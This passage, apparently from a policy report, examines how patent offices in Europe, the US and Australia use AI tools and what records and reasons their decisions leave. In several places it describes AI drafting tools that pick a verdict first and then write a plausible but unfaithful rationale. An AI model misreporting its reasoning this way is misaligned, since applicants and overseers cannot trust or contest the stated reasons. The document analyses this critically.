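The most ambitious plan was a pilot in which AI would pre-draft office actions. Aledo Lopez scheduled it for the beginning of 2026 and wrote that the AI would suggest "standard formulations and basic legal reasoning" so examiners could concentrate on the substance of the case.

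It is unclear whether the pilot started on time or what came of it. The EPO promises a "smart communication drafting tool" in its *Annual Work Plan 2026*, and Digital Watch's *European Patent Office expands AI use in patent examination* reports that the office has told a working party of its users about AI-assisted drafting, but neither is a result. It would be useful to know how often examiners changed the drafts, how often the drafts cited the wrong passage, and whether examiners who received a draft reached different decisions from those who did not.

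Basic legal reasoning may also be hard to separate from substance. A paragraph explaining what inventive step means is standard text, and little is lost if a machine writes it. The sentence "A skilled person would have used D2's technique to remove the repetitions first" looks like a standard step in an argument about inventive step, but it is the whole dispute in the mail-sorter case.

### The AI policy of February 2025

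The office's president approved a policy on AI in February 2025. In it, the EPO (2025) describes itself as "AI-friendly" and promises a "human-centric approach", which mainly means that humans will take final decisions and remain accountable for them. AI output will assist human judgment, not replace it. The office will not use wrong or incomplete AI output as a defence against liability for a decision.

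The office also takes note of the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but does not consider itself bound by either. The EPO is an international organisation, not an EU body, and relies on the administrative autonomy its own treaty gives it. It therefore largely writes the rules for its AI itself.

On transparency and explanation, the policy contains several separate commitments:

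- The office will manage the risk of opaque systems by measures that include adopting AI systems that "provide explanations for their decisions if required". The policy does not specify who can require an explanation, or what it has to contain.
- A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- For a limited-risk system, people must know that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and content that the system generates must be identifiable as such, or the office must inform the people exposed to it.
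- When the office gives third parties information based on AI-generated content, it will clearly communicate this.

None of these commitments requires an explanation to be faithful. An assistant "provides explanations" even if it picks a verdict first and then writes a convincing account of it. The second commitment comes closest to requiring faithfulness, since an examiner can hardly interpret a verdict properly without some idea of what led to it, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

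The policy's list of high-risk areas covers biometrics, education, employment, access to benefits, and disciplinary procedures, but not patent search and examination. Using AI to mark the exam that qualifies European patent attorneys is therefore high-risk, while using it to draft the refusal of an application one of them has filed is not. This follows the general pattern of the EU's AI Act, which is mostly concerned with harm to individuals. But some of the policy's criteria could support treating search and examination as high-risk, including how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can opt out of it, and how much power the body using the system has over them. An applicant for a European patent depends on the EPO and cannot opt out of the tools it uses.

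Before using a high-risk system, the office must test it and draw up technical documentation. The system must keep logs that make its operation traceable, and its design must allow effective human oversight. For a drafting tool outside that category, the policy requires a general assessment of risks and benefits but no logs, so an applicant who suspects that an examiner signed a draft without reading it might find that no evidence was ever recorded.

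A drafting tool might count as limited-risk, since that category includes AI used "to generate or manipulate content". The office would then have to mark generated text or tell the applicant about it. But the policy adds "deep fakes" in parentheses, which suggests that the category is meant for fake images and recordings. The promise to tell third parties about AI-generated information is also unclear, but it appears under a heading about services for third parties, so it fits the office's legal chatbot better than an office action.

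The policy also requires staff to verify AI output independently wherever possible, try to trace it to primary sources, and never use AI-generated content "without modification" in the office's papers or publications. If an office action counts as a paper, an examiner may not send out an AI draft unchanged. That rule is sensible, but an examiner could comply with it by changing a few words without opening D1.

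Article 24 of the office's data protection rules, which the policy quotes, also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The wording resembles the EU's rule on automated decisions. This right is of limited use to patent applicants, because it protects "data subjects", meaning individuals, and many applicants are companies. The office could also argue that an examiner's signature means the processing was not solely automated.

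The examination guidelines also mention AI, in a section that took effect in April 2026. It makes parties responsible for what they submit, whether or not an AI tool helped prepare it. A new paragraph adds that AI "can improve the quality and efficiency" of the office's own work and refers to the policy. The section seems to give applicants no right to learn when an examiner has used AI, since neither Mathys & Squire nor a second law firm, Marks & Clerk, mentions such a right in its summary. Mathys & Squire advises applicants to review all letters from the office carefully because AI may have helped to write them.

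### The staff's objection

The office's staff representatives think that a promise about final decisions does not cover most of the work. They made this case at staff assemblies on 5 June 2025, attended by 906 people in Munich and The Hague and 53 in Berlin, according to a staff message published by Techrights (2025), a website very critical of the office. *AI and Quality*, the EPO Staff Committee's slides for the assemblies, argues that AI can take intermediate steps, and that if nobody systematically reviews these, AI influences the final decision and humans lose control of it.

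Their main example is classification. Since June 2024 the office has used a procedure called autoclose in some technical fields. When another patent office or a non-authorised classifier has assigned symbols to a document, the system compares them with the AI's suggestions. If the two match under certain conditions, the system closes the file, and no authorised classifier at the EPO looks at it. The committee polled the examiners in charge of classification fields and received 247 responses. About 68% were dissatisfied with the results, 13% were satisfied, and 19% did not know that the procedure existed and so could not review it. People with complaints are more likely to answer a staff committee's poll, so the 68% may be too high.

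The office aims for 90% of classification tasks to need no human classification by 2028, up from 46% to 47% in 2025. In a letter that Techrights (2025) also published, the staff representatives asked the office's governing council to have that target revised.

The committee also disputes that humans take all the final decisions, because the office has automated some losses of rights, such as those that follow an unpaid fee. The EPO's digital transformation report confirms that some of these cases close without human involvement. The office can reasonably answer that, under the treaty, an application lapses by itself when certain deadlines pass, and the office only notifies the applicant, who can then ask for a proper decision. Still, an applicant who receives such a notice may see little difference between it and a decision.

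Finally, the committee points to incentives. Examiners are under pressure to work fast, and a chatbot's answer can look professional. Reusing it saves time, and examiners get little credit for reviewing it critically.

The office does not seem to have answered the point about intermediate steps directly. According to the committee, management's reply to an earlier open letter showed only that it meant to inform staff about the policy, not to consult them. The committee also quotes a vice-president as telling an April 2025 meeting that people still did the work in areas where AI had not met the quality standard. Brasfalean (2025), in *EPO Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, recorded that the office assured member states at another meeting that month that AI "supports and complements" human decisions without replacing them. Staff complain that this assurance covers only the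 last step.

Aledo Lopez gives a better defence in his article on searching, though he does not address it to the staff. Examiners decide which of the suggested documents are relevant and how to cite them. A team of three examiners, which the office calls the Active Search Division, then checks every search report and written opinion before it goes out.

This answers the objection quite well for documents that PreSearch finds. An examiner who has read D1 has a real reason for objecting, even if software suggested the document.

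It is a weaker answer for documents that PreSearch misses. Suppose the newspaper-archive document, D2, comes 400th on the list. The three examiners can check every citation in the report without discovering that a better one exists. The office will then probably grant a patent it should have refused, and the applicant will have no reason to complain. A competitor may find D2 years later. The duty to give reasons does little here, because it produces detailed explanations mainly for people who lose.

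The objection is strongest against drafting, where the intermediate step can be the judgment itself, such as whether a skilled person would have combined D1 and D2. Having three examiners is better than having one only if at least one of them considers the question before reading the answer in the draft.

### ChatGPT and the skilled person

In April 2025, a board of appeal had to consider a language model's opinion, which came from a party rather than an examiner. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1193/23* (2025) concerned a patent owned by Rieter, a maker of textile machinery, on a method for safely starting and stopping the rotors of a spinning machine. The rotors run in magnetic bearings, and a control system keeps them in position. In the claimed method, the machine checks this position control or the data connection to the motor, and blocks or stops the rotor if it finds a fault. Saurer,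 a competitor, opposed the patent and appealed after the office's opposition division upheld it in amended form.

An earlier patent described a machine that continuously measured the air gap in the bearing and switched off the drive when the gap went outside its limits. Rieter argued that this was different because to "check" something (*überprüfen*) is to test it once, whereas the earlier machine "monitored" (*überwachen*) the gap. It also argued that "position control" meant the device, not the process of controlling, so checking it meant testing whether the device worked. At the hearing, Rieter's side read out answers from ChatGPT that supported these interpretations.

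The board gave the answers no weight. Rieter had not filed them in writing, so the board could not take their exact content into account. The board considered them irrelevant in any case, because a claim means what a skilled person in the particular technical field would have understood by it at the relevant date. The growing use of chatbots did not justify assuming that an answer reflects that understanding, since the user does not know what data the model was trained on and the answer can depend heavily on the context and the precise wording of the question. Rieter could have used specialist literature to show how people in the field used the words, but it submitted none. The board found that the claim was not new. Rieter's fallback versions also failed, and the patent was revoked, as IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025) reports.

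The board's further remarks were not strictly necessary, because it had already found that the answers were not on file. But they follow an earlier decision, T 206/22, in which another party also relied on ChatGPT to interpret a claim.

Most of these reasons would also apply to an examiner's model, though with different force. The point about wording applies almost unchanged. Asking "Does D1 suggest ignoring unhelpful sentences?" encourages the model to answer yes, while asking "Which features of the claim are missing from D1?" might lead the same model to find (c) missing. An applicant who sees only the finished letter does not know which question the examiner asked.

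The relevant date may be an even bigger problem for examiners. Inventive step is judged as of the filing date, which may be several years ago, and a model trained on recent text has learned about later developments, possibly including the applicant's own published application and products that copied it. Everyone now removes near-duplicate sentences before classifying a document, so the model might treat that step as routine even if it wasn't at the filing date. The American Board's judges made a similar mistake in *NuVasive*. Telling the model to ignore later developments may help, but an examiner can't easily check whether it worked.

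The objection about unknown training data is weaker against the office. It builds some of its own models, including a classifier trained on millions of patent applications, so it may know fairly well what is in their training data, though the applicant does not. The office also plans to use models developed with outside companies, such as a text-recognition system from Mistral AI, and may know less about how those were trained.

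An examiner's letter is in writing by definition, so missing paperwork would rarely be a problem, but the letter may not show what the model contributed. If the examiner asks DFR-AI what a term in the claim means and adopts the answer, the letter will contain the interpretation but probably not its source.

None of this bars examiners from using a model. The board in T 1193/23 was considering ChatGPT's answers as evidence. An examiner who uses a model to find paragraph 15 of D1, and then reads it, relies on D1 as the evidence. The decision matters when no source supports the model's statement, for example when a draft asserts, without citing a document, that skilled people commonly removed repeated sentences before classifying a text. Under the EPO's guidelines, an examiner may assert common general knowledge without proof until the applicant challenges it, and must then produce evidence,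 such as a textbook. The model's own answer would be a poor substitute. An applicant who suspects that a model wrote such a statement can therefore dispute it without proving where it came from.

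## The United States patent office's AI tools and the record they leave

When a USPTO examiner searches with AI, the application's public file records that, and often includes the query and the documents returned. The office does not appear to have explained what the file will show when AI helps write the reasons for a decision. So far this has mattered little, because the AI tools examiners use in their official work mostly rank documents and leave the reasoning to the examiners. But the office plans tools that would match claim features to passages and draft arguments, and in October 2026 its acting head of patents was talking about AI agents for examiners.

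### Similarity Search

Examiners of utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how an invention works, have had the Similarity Search tool since September 2022. According to the USPTO, it builds a query from the text of the application and returns a ranked list of documents. The examiner can adjust the search by emphasising parts of the text or choosing classification symbols. The tool does not match the features of a claim to paragraphs in those documents or write reasons. For the mail-sorter claim, it might list D1 third, and the examiner would still have to open D1 to find paragraph 15. A related feature, More Like This, looks for documents similar to one the examiner has already found.

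Examiners use these features often. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) gives an official's figure of almost 850,000 uses between March 2024 and February 2025, apparently for AI search as a whole. Similarity Search was optional at first, but in October 2025 the office made it compulsory for utility and plant applications. Hanlon (2025), an assistant commissioner, told examiners this in *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP*, a memo on changes to their manual.

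From the start, a USPTO notice has required the examiner's search history to indicate the use of Similarity Search, so that the public knows AI performed part of the search. Mondaq's *USPTO Integrates New AI Based Functionality With Examiner Search Tools* adds that when an examiner selects a query for the search notes, the notes list the query and every document it retrieved, along with the emphasised text and classification symbols if these are public.

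That is a fairly good record, with some gaps. Under those rules, an examiner who ran four queries and selected one would leave full details of only that one. Hanlon's memo also clarified the recording requirements, though, so practice may now be stricter. The list does not show which documents the examiner opened. Outsiders can't repeat the search because the office decided not to give the public access to the tool, according to its notice on More Like This (USPTO, 2022). Examiners do not seem to have to record the model's version, so even the office might struggle to reproduce an old ranking after an update.

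Examiners of design patents, which protect how a product looks, have a separate tool called DesignVision that searches by image. The USPTO (2025) requires the search history to show when an examiner has used it. According to IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025), the record includes the filters, the results and the number of images in the query, but not the images themselves. An applicant can therefore see what the tool found without knowing which images the examiner gave it.

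### Search results before examination

In October 2025 the office also began the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot, or ASAP!, which sent AI search results to applicants. An applicant paid a fee and received up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, before an examiner took up the application. Someone who had claimed only features (a) and (b) of the mail sorter and saw D1 at the top of the list could add (c) before the first office action. Applicants could also postpone examination, or abandon the application and get some of their fees back.

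According to the USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the AI used the application's text and classification symbols to look for similar patent documents. The office had trained the models on public patent data, including citations between documents and people's ratings of how similar documents were. It left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners, which might have biased the results.

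The list contains document numbers, dates, inventors' names and classification symbols, but no paragraph references or reasons. The office does not treat it as a notification under section 132, so the duty to state reasons does not apply.

A copy of the list goes into the public file. Most of the query is also there, because it came from the application itself. The file shows less clearly what the examiner did with the list. Examiners have to consider the documents, but they need to cite only those they rely on in a rejection. If D1 is first on the list and the examiner allows the claim without mentioning it, the file will not show whether the examiner read D1 and found that it lacked (c) or never opened it. The office's web page on the pilot, also called *Automated Search Pilot Program*, warns that examiners of later applications that continue the first one will not necessarily consider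 the listed documents.

Few applicants joined the pilot. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) reports that by 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, although it had 3,200 places and had waived the $450 fee in March. One attorney complained that three of the ten documents on a list were "at best tangentially relevant" and that the other seven were much worse. That is only one list, but the office has done little to show that the others were better. It has since closed the pilot, and *AI Use at the USPTO*, from the law firm newsletter OBWB, notes that little information has come out since then.

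The office had promised to evaluate the outcomes, following guidance from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2025 the GAO found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of 14 pilots to inform decisions about expanding them.

### Plans for drafting

In June 2025 the office asked companies what AI they could offer for examination. In a slide presentation, *USPTO Hour*, office officials Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues (2025) described the tools it wanted. One would search the prior art and write a report comparing it with the claims. Another would draft objections to formal defects, unclear claims and unpatentable subject matter. A third would turn an examiner's notes, including a brief description of the relevant prior art, into a complete office action.

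A tool that writes up an examiner's notes, much like the EPO's, could preserve the real reasons. In the search report, the model itself compares D1 with the claim. An office action could read the same either way, so the applicant would need some other record to know whether the examiner or the model had made the comparison.

Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), the law firm's account of a webinar with senior officials, reports that as of April 2026 examiners were not yet allowed to use generative AI, the kind that writes text, for official examination. Supervisors had been testing a tool since the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The office planned small pilots over the following twelve months, starting with tasks such as interpreting claims, summarising inventions and mapping claims to cited passages. Its longer list of planned features includes suggesting combinations of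 documents and drafting reasons why they would have been obvious. Such a tool could propose combining D1 with D2 and write the argument for doing so before the examiner had thought about either document.

In Snell & Wilmer's account, stakeholders described four guardrails as non-negotiable:

- The examiner remains the author of record and makes the final decision.
- Every suggestion must be traceable to specific sources.
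- The tool must run in a secure, authorised environment.
- The system must be explainable and auditable.

Traceability would help to ground drafts but would not ensure that they are faithful, since it does not rule out the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues found. An auditable system would be more useful, but the guardrail does not specify who may audit it. A log that the office never puts in the file would not help an applicant.

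In October 2026, Barry Schindler, by then acting commissioner for patents, said he expected AI agents to shorten the review process to one year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). This suggests that agents would do some of the preparatory work and leave examiners more time to talk to applicants. The remark leaves unclear whether agents would rank documents, map features to passages or draft reasons, and those uses need quite different records.

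The trademark side of the office has gone further. According to the USPTO's *Head of the class*, all its work units, including the attorneys who examine trademark applications, have had access to a language-model tool called Scout since 1 July 2026. OBWB reports that Scout lets users choose among models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If patent examiners get the same choice, a note in the file that an examiner "used Scout" would not identify the model.

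### What an applicant or a court could reconstruct

| Tool | What it produces | What the public file keeps | What is lost or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity Search | Ranked documents | A note that the examiner used AI; for selected queries, the query and all documents retrieved | Apparently the model version; which documents the examiner opened |
| ASAP! | Up to ten ranked documents | The list, and the application text behind the query | The model version; why each document ranked where it did; whether the examiner read those not cited |
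| DesignVision | Similar designs | The number of query images, the filters and the results | The query images |
| Planned drafting tools | Feature-to-passage maps and draft reasons | The office action the examiner signs | Whether the file will include the prompt, model version, draft or edits |
| Agents | Unclear | The office action the examiner signs | Whether the file will include anything the agent did |

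Suppose an examiner rejects the three-feature mail-sorter claim over D1 and D2. The search notes might show that Similarity Search returned D1 near the top, but returned D2 only after the examiner emphasised the words about near-duplicate sentences. That would suggest the examiner found D2 by searching for the applicant's own idea. This is normal in a patent search, but the applicant can use it to argue that nobody who merely wanted a better mail sorter would have looked in a newspaper archive.

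The applicant would learn much less if a tool had proposed the combination. The signed office action would contain the argument, but perhaps not the prompt. It also might not show whether the model had found the claim allowable on the first run and obvious on the second, or had suggested twenty combinations from which the examiner kept the one that read best. A court that wanted to know whether the signed reasons were the real ones would naturally ask for the draft and the examiner's edits.

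### Rai's case against full transparency

In *Machine Learning at the Patent Office*, Rai (2019), a law professor at Duke University, argued that the patent office was demanding too much transparency from its search tools. In 2018 the office told potential suppliers that their systems must be transparent both to it and to the general public, and that "Black box solutions will not be accepted." AI Patents, a supplier that had won a contract in 2016, did not get another, and by its own account a dispute over full transparency was one of the obstacles.

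Rai distinguishes transparency to the public from explainability, which is how well the relevant people can understand the way a system reached its output. Publishing a machine-learning system's source code makes the system easier to copy and may explain little, because the code shows how the system learns but not the decision rule it learned from the data. Rai would therefore let suppliers keep trade secrets from the public, but the office would inspect everything, and judges could examine confidential material in private. The office should still publish data on how well its tools perform.

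How much explanation is needed depends on the stakes. Rai cites a Texas case in which a court let teachers pursue a challenge to a secret algorithm whose scores could get them fired. Patent applicants have a weaker claim to constitutional protection, because a patent application, unlike a granted patent, is not property for this purpose.

The main argument is that it usually doesn't matter how an examiner found a document such as D1, because anyone can read it and dispute what it discloses. The examiner does have to explain why D1 defeats the claim, but a person produces that explanation.

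Rai makes an exception for documents from distant fields. For an obviousness rejection, a document must come from the same field as the invention or be reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. Rai suggests that if an applicant objected that newspaper storage has nothing to do with sorting mail, the office could defend D2 by explaining how its model measures conceptual similarity, and that a simple model would make this easier. This defense is less convincing because Similarity Search compares D2 with an application that already contains the solution, so a high score may only mean that both documents describe deleting near-duplicate sentences. The legal question is whether someone with the problem but not the solution would have consulted D2.

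Full transparency would also help applicants game the system, for instance by choosing words the search is likely to miss. The US tax authority may withhold the scores it uses to select returns for audit, partly under legal exemptions for law enforcement that the patent office lacks. Rai thinks suppliers' trade secrets could provide some of the same protection.

Rai's main argument relies on a person doing the reasoning, so it does not apply well to tools that draft text. Rai hoped AI search would give examiners more time to develop a clear record of their legal reasoning, but a drafting tool does some of that work itself. The argument still holds for simple statements of fact, because an applicant can check whether D1 discloses feature (b) by reading paragraph 15, regardless of who or what wrote the statement. It is much weaker for a judgment such as whether a skilled person would have combined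 D1 with D2, which reading a single paragraph cannot settle.

The point about source code applies even more strongly to language models, because nobody could learn from a model's code why it produced "not novel" in a particular case. The prompt, the draft and the edits would be more informative, and the office could disclose them without revealing how the model works.

Another worry is that applicants could game the tools. If they discovered that a drafting tool favoured long claims, they would pad theirs. That is a reason to be careful about publishing a tool's known weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to withhold the draft of an applicant's own rejection. If the office objected to releasing the draft, a judge could review it in private, as Rai proposed for trade secrets.

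The office seems to have moved towards Rai's position. Its 2018 ban on black boxes is hard to reconcile with offering a range of commercial language models, most of which outsiders cannot inspect.

### Time to check

All of the office's plans leave the final judgment to examiners, who are short of time. In November 2026 the GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* reported that the office was trying to reduce its backlog by cutting examiners' training, making them review more applications and expanding AI search. The backlog fell from about 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, but the target is under 599,000. Over the same period, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%.

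Attrition among examiners also rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and the GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach its target before 2031 unless the rate falls. People the GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union and former officials, warned that the heavier workload and reduced training could keep attrition high and lower the quality of examination. These findings don't cover drafting tools, but they matter for them because a new examiner with less training is probably less likely to notice that a fluent draft misstates paragraph 18.

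In a 2015 GAO survey that Rai cites, 67% of examiners already reported having less time than they needed for prior art searches. In six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, described in IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025), participants overwhelmingly said that their evaluations depended on production quotas, not on how thorough their searches were or how sound their decisions were. Examiners earn credit toward the quotas by completing tasks, so an examiner who checks every line of a draft has less time to earn credit than one who skims it.

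AI could give examiners more time for checking, if the office let them keep the time it saves. Rai cites an estimate by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman that doubling examiners' hours might cost $660 million a year, and that savings from fewer rounds of examination and fewer lawsuits would more than cover it. Rai uses the figure to argue for cheaper AI search, but it is also a reason not to raise examiners' quotas to use up all the time AI saves.

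Rai describes an experiment in which Prithwiraj Choudhury and colleagues, in cooperation with the office, randomly assigned business school students to search for prior art with either traditional keyword search or Sigma, an experimental tool developed at the office. Students with a computer science background searched more efficiently with Sigma, while the others did better with keyword search, even though it returned more irrelevant documents. This suggests that a tool that helps one examiner may hinder another. However, the participants were not examiners, and the experiment did not measure how often people accept a wrong suggestion.

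In its own pilots, the office could test whether examiners catch errors in drafts. It could plant errors, such as a false statement that paragraph 18 describes dropping repetitive sentences, and count how many end up in the signed office action. According to Snell & Wilmer, the measures it has announced include time saved, the clarity of first office actions, changes in the later rounds of examination, and examiner satisfaction. Time saved and satisfaction could both be high even if examiners signed every draft unread.

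## Decisions made by a computer: Australian and European Union rules

The American and European patent offices promise that a person will make the final decision. Australian law does not require this, because the Patents Act 1990 allows a computer program to make decisions in place of the Commissioner of Patents. European Union law restricts decisions made without a human and gives the people affected a right to an explanation. That right comes unusually close to requiring the real reasons for a decision, but it will rarely help a patent applicant.

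### Section 223A

Section 223A of the Australian Act lets the Commissioner "arrange for the use, under the Commissioner's control, of computer programs" for any purpose for which the Commissioner may or must make a decision under the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). The law treats the program's decision as the Commissioner's own. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) quoted the same words in its 2026 audit of AI at IP Australia, the country's intellectual property office.

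IP Australia's early consultation paper, *Expanded use of automated processes*, proposed automating simple, high-volume decisions "involving no exercise of judgement". Section 223A has no such limit. Its wording would allow a program to decide whether a skilled person would have combined D1 with D2. *Computerised IP decision-making*, a summary of the bill by the law firm AJ Park, shows that the same package also covered trade marks, designs and plant breeder's rights.

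Australia has told the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) that the Commissioner delegates no powers to the program and can review and undo its decisions. This makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't mean that anyone has looked at the application.

The Commissioner may substitute a new decision for a program's if satisfied that the program's decision is "incorrect". A correct decision with bad reasons doesn't meet that condition. For example, if a program refused the two-feature mail-sorter claim because of similar titles, the Commissioner couldn't replace the refusal, which would still be correct because D1 discloses both features.

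Section 223A doesn't contain a duty to give reasons either. Other parts of the Act give applicants some protection. The Commissioner generally has to give applicants a chance to be heard before exercising a discretion against them. Applicants can take certain decisions to a tribunal, and a written notice of such a decision must mention this, although omitting it doesn't invalidate the decision. An applicant who is refused a patent can appeal to the Federal Court, which considers the matter afresh.

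There is also a general federal statute, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. With some exceptions, it lets a person affected by a decision request a written statement of the findings, the evidence for them and the reasons. This works well enough when an official made the decision and can remember why. If a program made it, someone at the office may have to write the statement afterwards, even though no official reached the decision. The law treats the decision as the Commissioner's, but the Commissioner had no reasons for it that the statement could report.

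### What IP Australia has automated

The office has used the power cautiously so far. It had 30 AI tools in May 2026, and according to the ANAO, none decides the outcome of an application. Four are used in patent examination. Two of these rate the relevance of earlier documents or foreign versions of the same application, and examiners can see which text led to the rating. A third sorts applications by technical field.

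The fourth, Outcomes Based Directions, did make a decision. Australian applicants have up to five years to request examination, but the Commissioner can direct them to do so within two months. The tool used machine learning to pick applications that were probably ready, and sent the directions automatically. No staff reviewed them first, and the letters did not mention that AI had selected the application. IP Australia introduced the tool in mid-2021 and has not used it since that December, because its examiners already had enough work.

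Such a direction is a minor decision, and applicants could appeal. But the power to give one is the only power that the Act expressly exempts from the duty to hear the applicant first. The letter sent to applicants would have contained no sign that a model had chosen them.

IP Australia now says in *Celebrating AI modernisation this Innovation Month* that all its AI and automated decision tools are subject to human oversight. The auditors found the office's use of AI in patents largely effective, but its paperwork was incomplete. Only 13 of the 30 tools had a finished and endorsed risk assessment, and the office had not started the periodic reviews its own policy requires. These gaps might matter legally if IP Australia let a language model decide applications, because section 223A requires the program to be under the Commissioner's control. It's fairly clear what control means for a program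 that follows fixed rules, but much less clear for a model whose behaviour nobody specified in advance.

### The letter in *Pintarich*

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case about a form letter, is the main Australian case on decisions produced by a computer when no statute like section 223A applies.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, noted that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He then keyed some details into a template, and a computer system generated and sent a letter that he had not read. According to the letter, the office would accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, inclusive of interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time.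 A few months later, the office demanded another $344,604.90.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision of this kind needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much.

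AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, traces the two-part test to an earlier immigration case. The majority admitted that the earlier case had raised a different issue, because nobody there doubted that the official had reached a conclusion. They also accepted that their test might not suit every context, that the result might seem unfair to Pintarich, and that people might now wonder whether they could rely on official letters. But they considered the facts unusual and unlikely to recur often.

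Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the authority to waive the interest, and had the letter sent. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, receives it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer privately meant.

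Kerr's argument about how often this will happen seems stronger. Sending out unread text from a template was an unusual mistake in 2014, but people who use language models are routinely tempted to send text they haven't read.

### Machine-written refusals after *Pintarich*

*Pintarich* probably wouldn't matter if IP Australia let a program refuse an application under section 223A, because the statute itself treats the program's output as a decision. Parliament passed that section a few months after the judgment, but almost certainly not in response to it, since IP Australia had consulted on the idea years earlier. The case matters more when an examiner signs a refusal that a model drafted.

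An examiner who read D1 and agreed with the draft has made a decision on either view. The majority required a conclusion but did not require the examiner to have written the sentences explaining it.

If the examiner signed without reading anything, an applicant could use the majority's test to argue that nobody had decided the application. The trial judge had looked for "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", and the majority relied on that finding. The office would answer that the examiner did reach a conclusion, namely that the claim failed because the tool had returned "not novel". The judges didn't specify how much thought is enough, and they didn't need to, because Celantano had given the waiver no thought when the letter went out. Under Kerr's approach the refusal is plainly a decision, and the applicant would have to attack it on ordinary grounds, such as an error of law or an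 unfair procedure.

The majority's test could also hurt applicants. Suppose a drafting tool sends out a letter accepting the two-feature claim when the examiner meant to object, and the applicant raises money relying on the letter. On the majority's reasoning, the office could argue that it had never decided to accept the claim, just as the tax office avoided being bound by its own letter. Under Kerr's approach, the letter would bind the office until someone lawfully set it aside or corrected it.

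Neither approach tests whether the stated reasons are the real ones. An examiner might reject a claim over D1 after a careful comparison and sign a letter that gives a different ground, and the majority would still find both a conclusion and an expression of it. But the Australian court did examine what an official had actually thought. Celantano testified about what he had typed, read and meant to decide, and the outcome depended on his testimony. An American applicant would struggle to get that kind of evidence after *Morgan*.

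### Reform in Australia since 2018

The proposals since then mostly concern openness about automation and fall well short of requiring faithful reasons. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended that people should have a right to ask how a largely automated decision came about, if it has legal effects or others of comparable weight. The government's response in April 2026, as reported by the ANAO, was much vaguer, promising to ensure the transparent use of automated decision-making.

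From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions for which they use computer programs and the kinds of personal information involved. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on how to apply this duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty covers programs that only assist with a decision, if the assistance is substantial and direct. But a privacy policy describes decisions in general, so an applicant will not learn from it why a program objected to a particular claim.

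The OAIC's earlier report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and recommended ways for them to publish more about what they do. The Attorney-General's Department has also consulted on rules for automated decisions across the federal government.

Government policy on AI has also become stricter. The version released in December 2025 covers any AI that will materially influence administrative decisions affecting individuals or organisations, and requires agencies to have a register of these uses by December 2026. When the ANAO finished its audit, IP Australia was still working out which of its tools belonged on the register.

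### "Actually applied"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much more demanding. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains that Article 22 restricts decisions made without any human intervention if they have legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. They are allowed only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. The organisation must then provide safeguards, including meaningful information about the logic of the decision and a chance to challenge it.

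The Court of Justice of the EU considered what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information firm, suggested she could not afford it. She asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court found the firm's answer inadequate. The dispute was about what a proper answer would contain.

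The Court held that the controller (the organisation responsible for the data processing) must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The person needs to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

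Dun & Bradstreet had also objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court answered that the controller must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Rai proposed something similar for the American patent office's search tools.

### Would a model's rationale be enough?

Suppose this rule covered patents, and a model refused the two-feature claim with the words "D1 discloses (a) in paragraph 12 and (b) in paragraph 15". The rationale is concise, and the applicant can understand it. But if the verdict depended on similar titles, the rationale doesn't describe the principles actually applied, even if it describes D1 accurately.

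The model's numerical weights, by contrast, would accurately represent the process but be useless to the applicant. The Court asks for an explanation that is both accurate and readable, and nobody yet knows how to produce one reliably for a language model.

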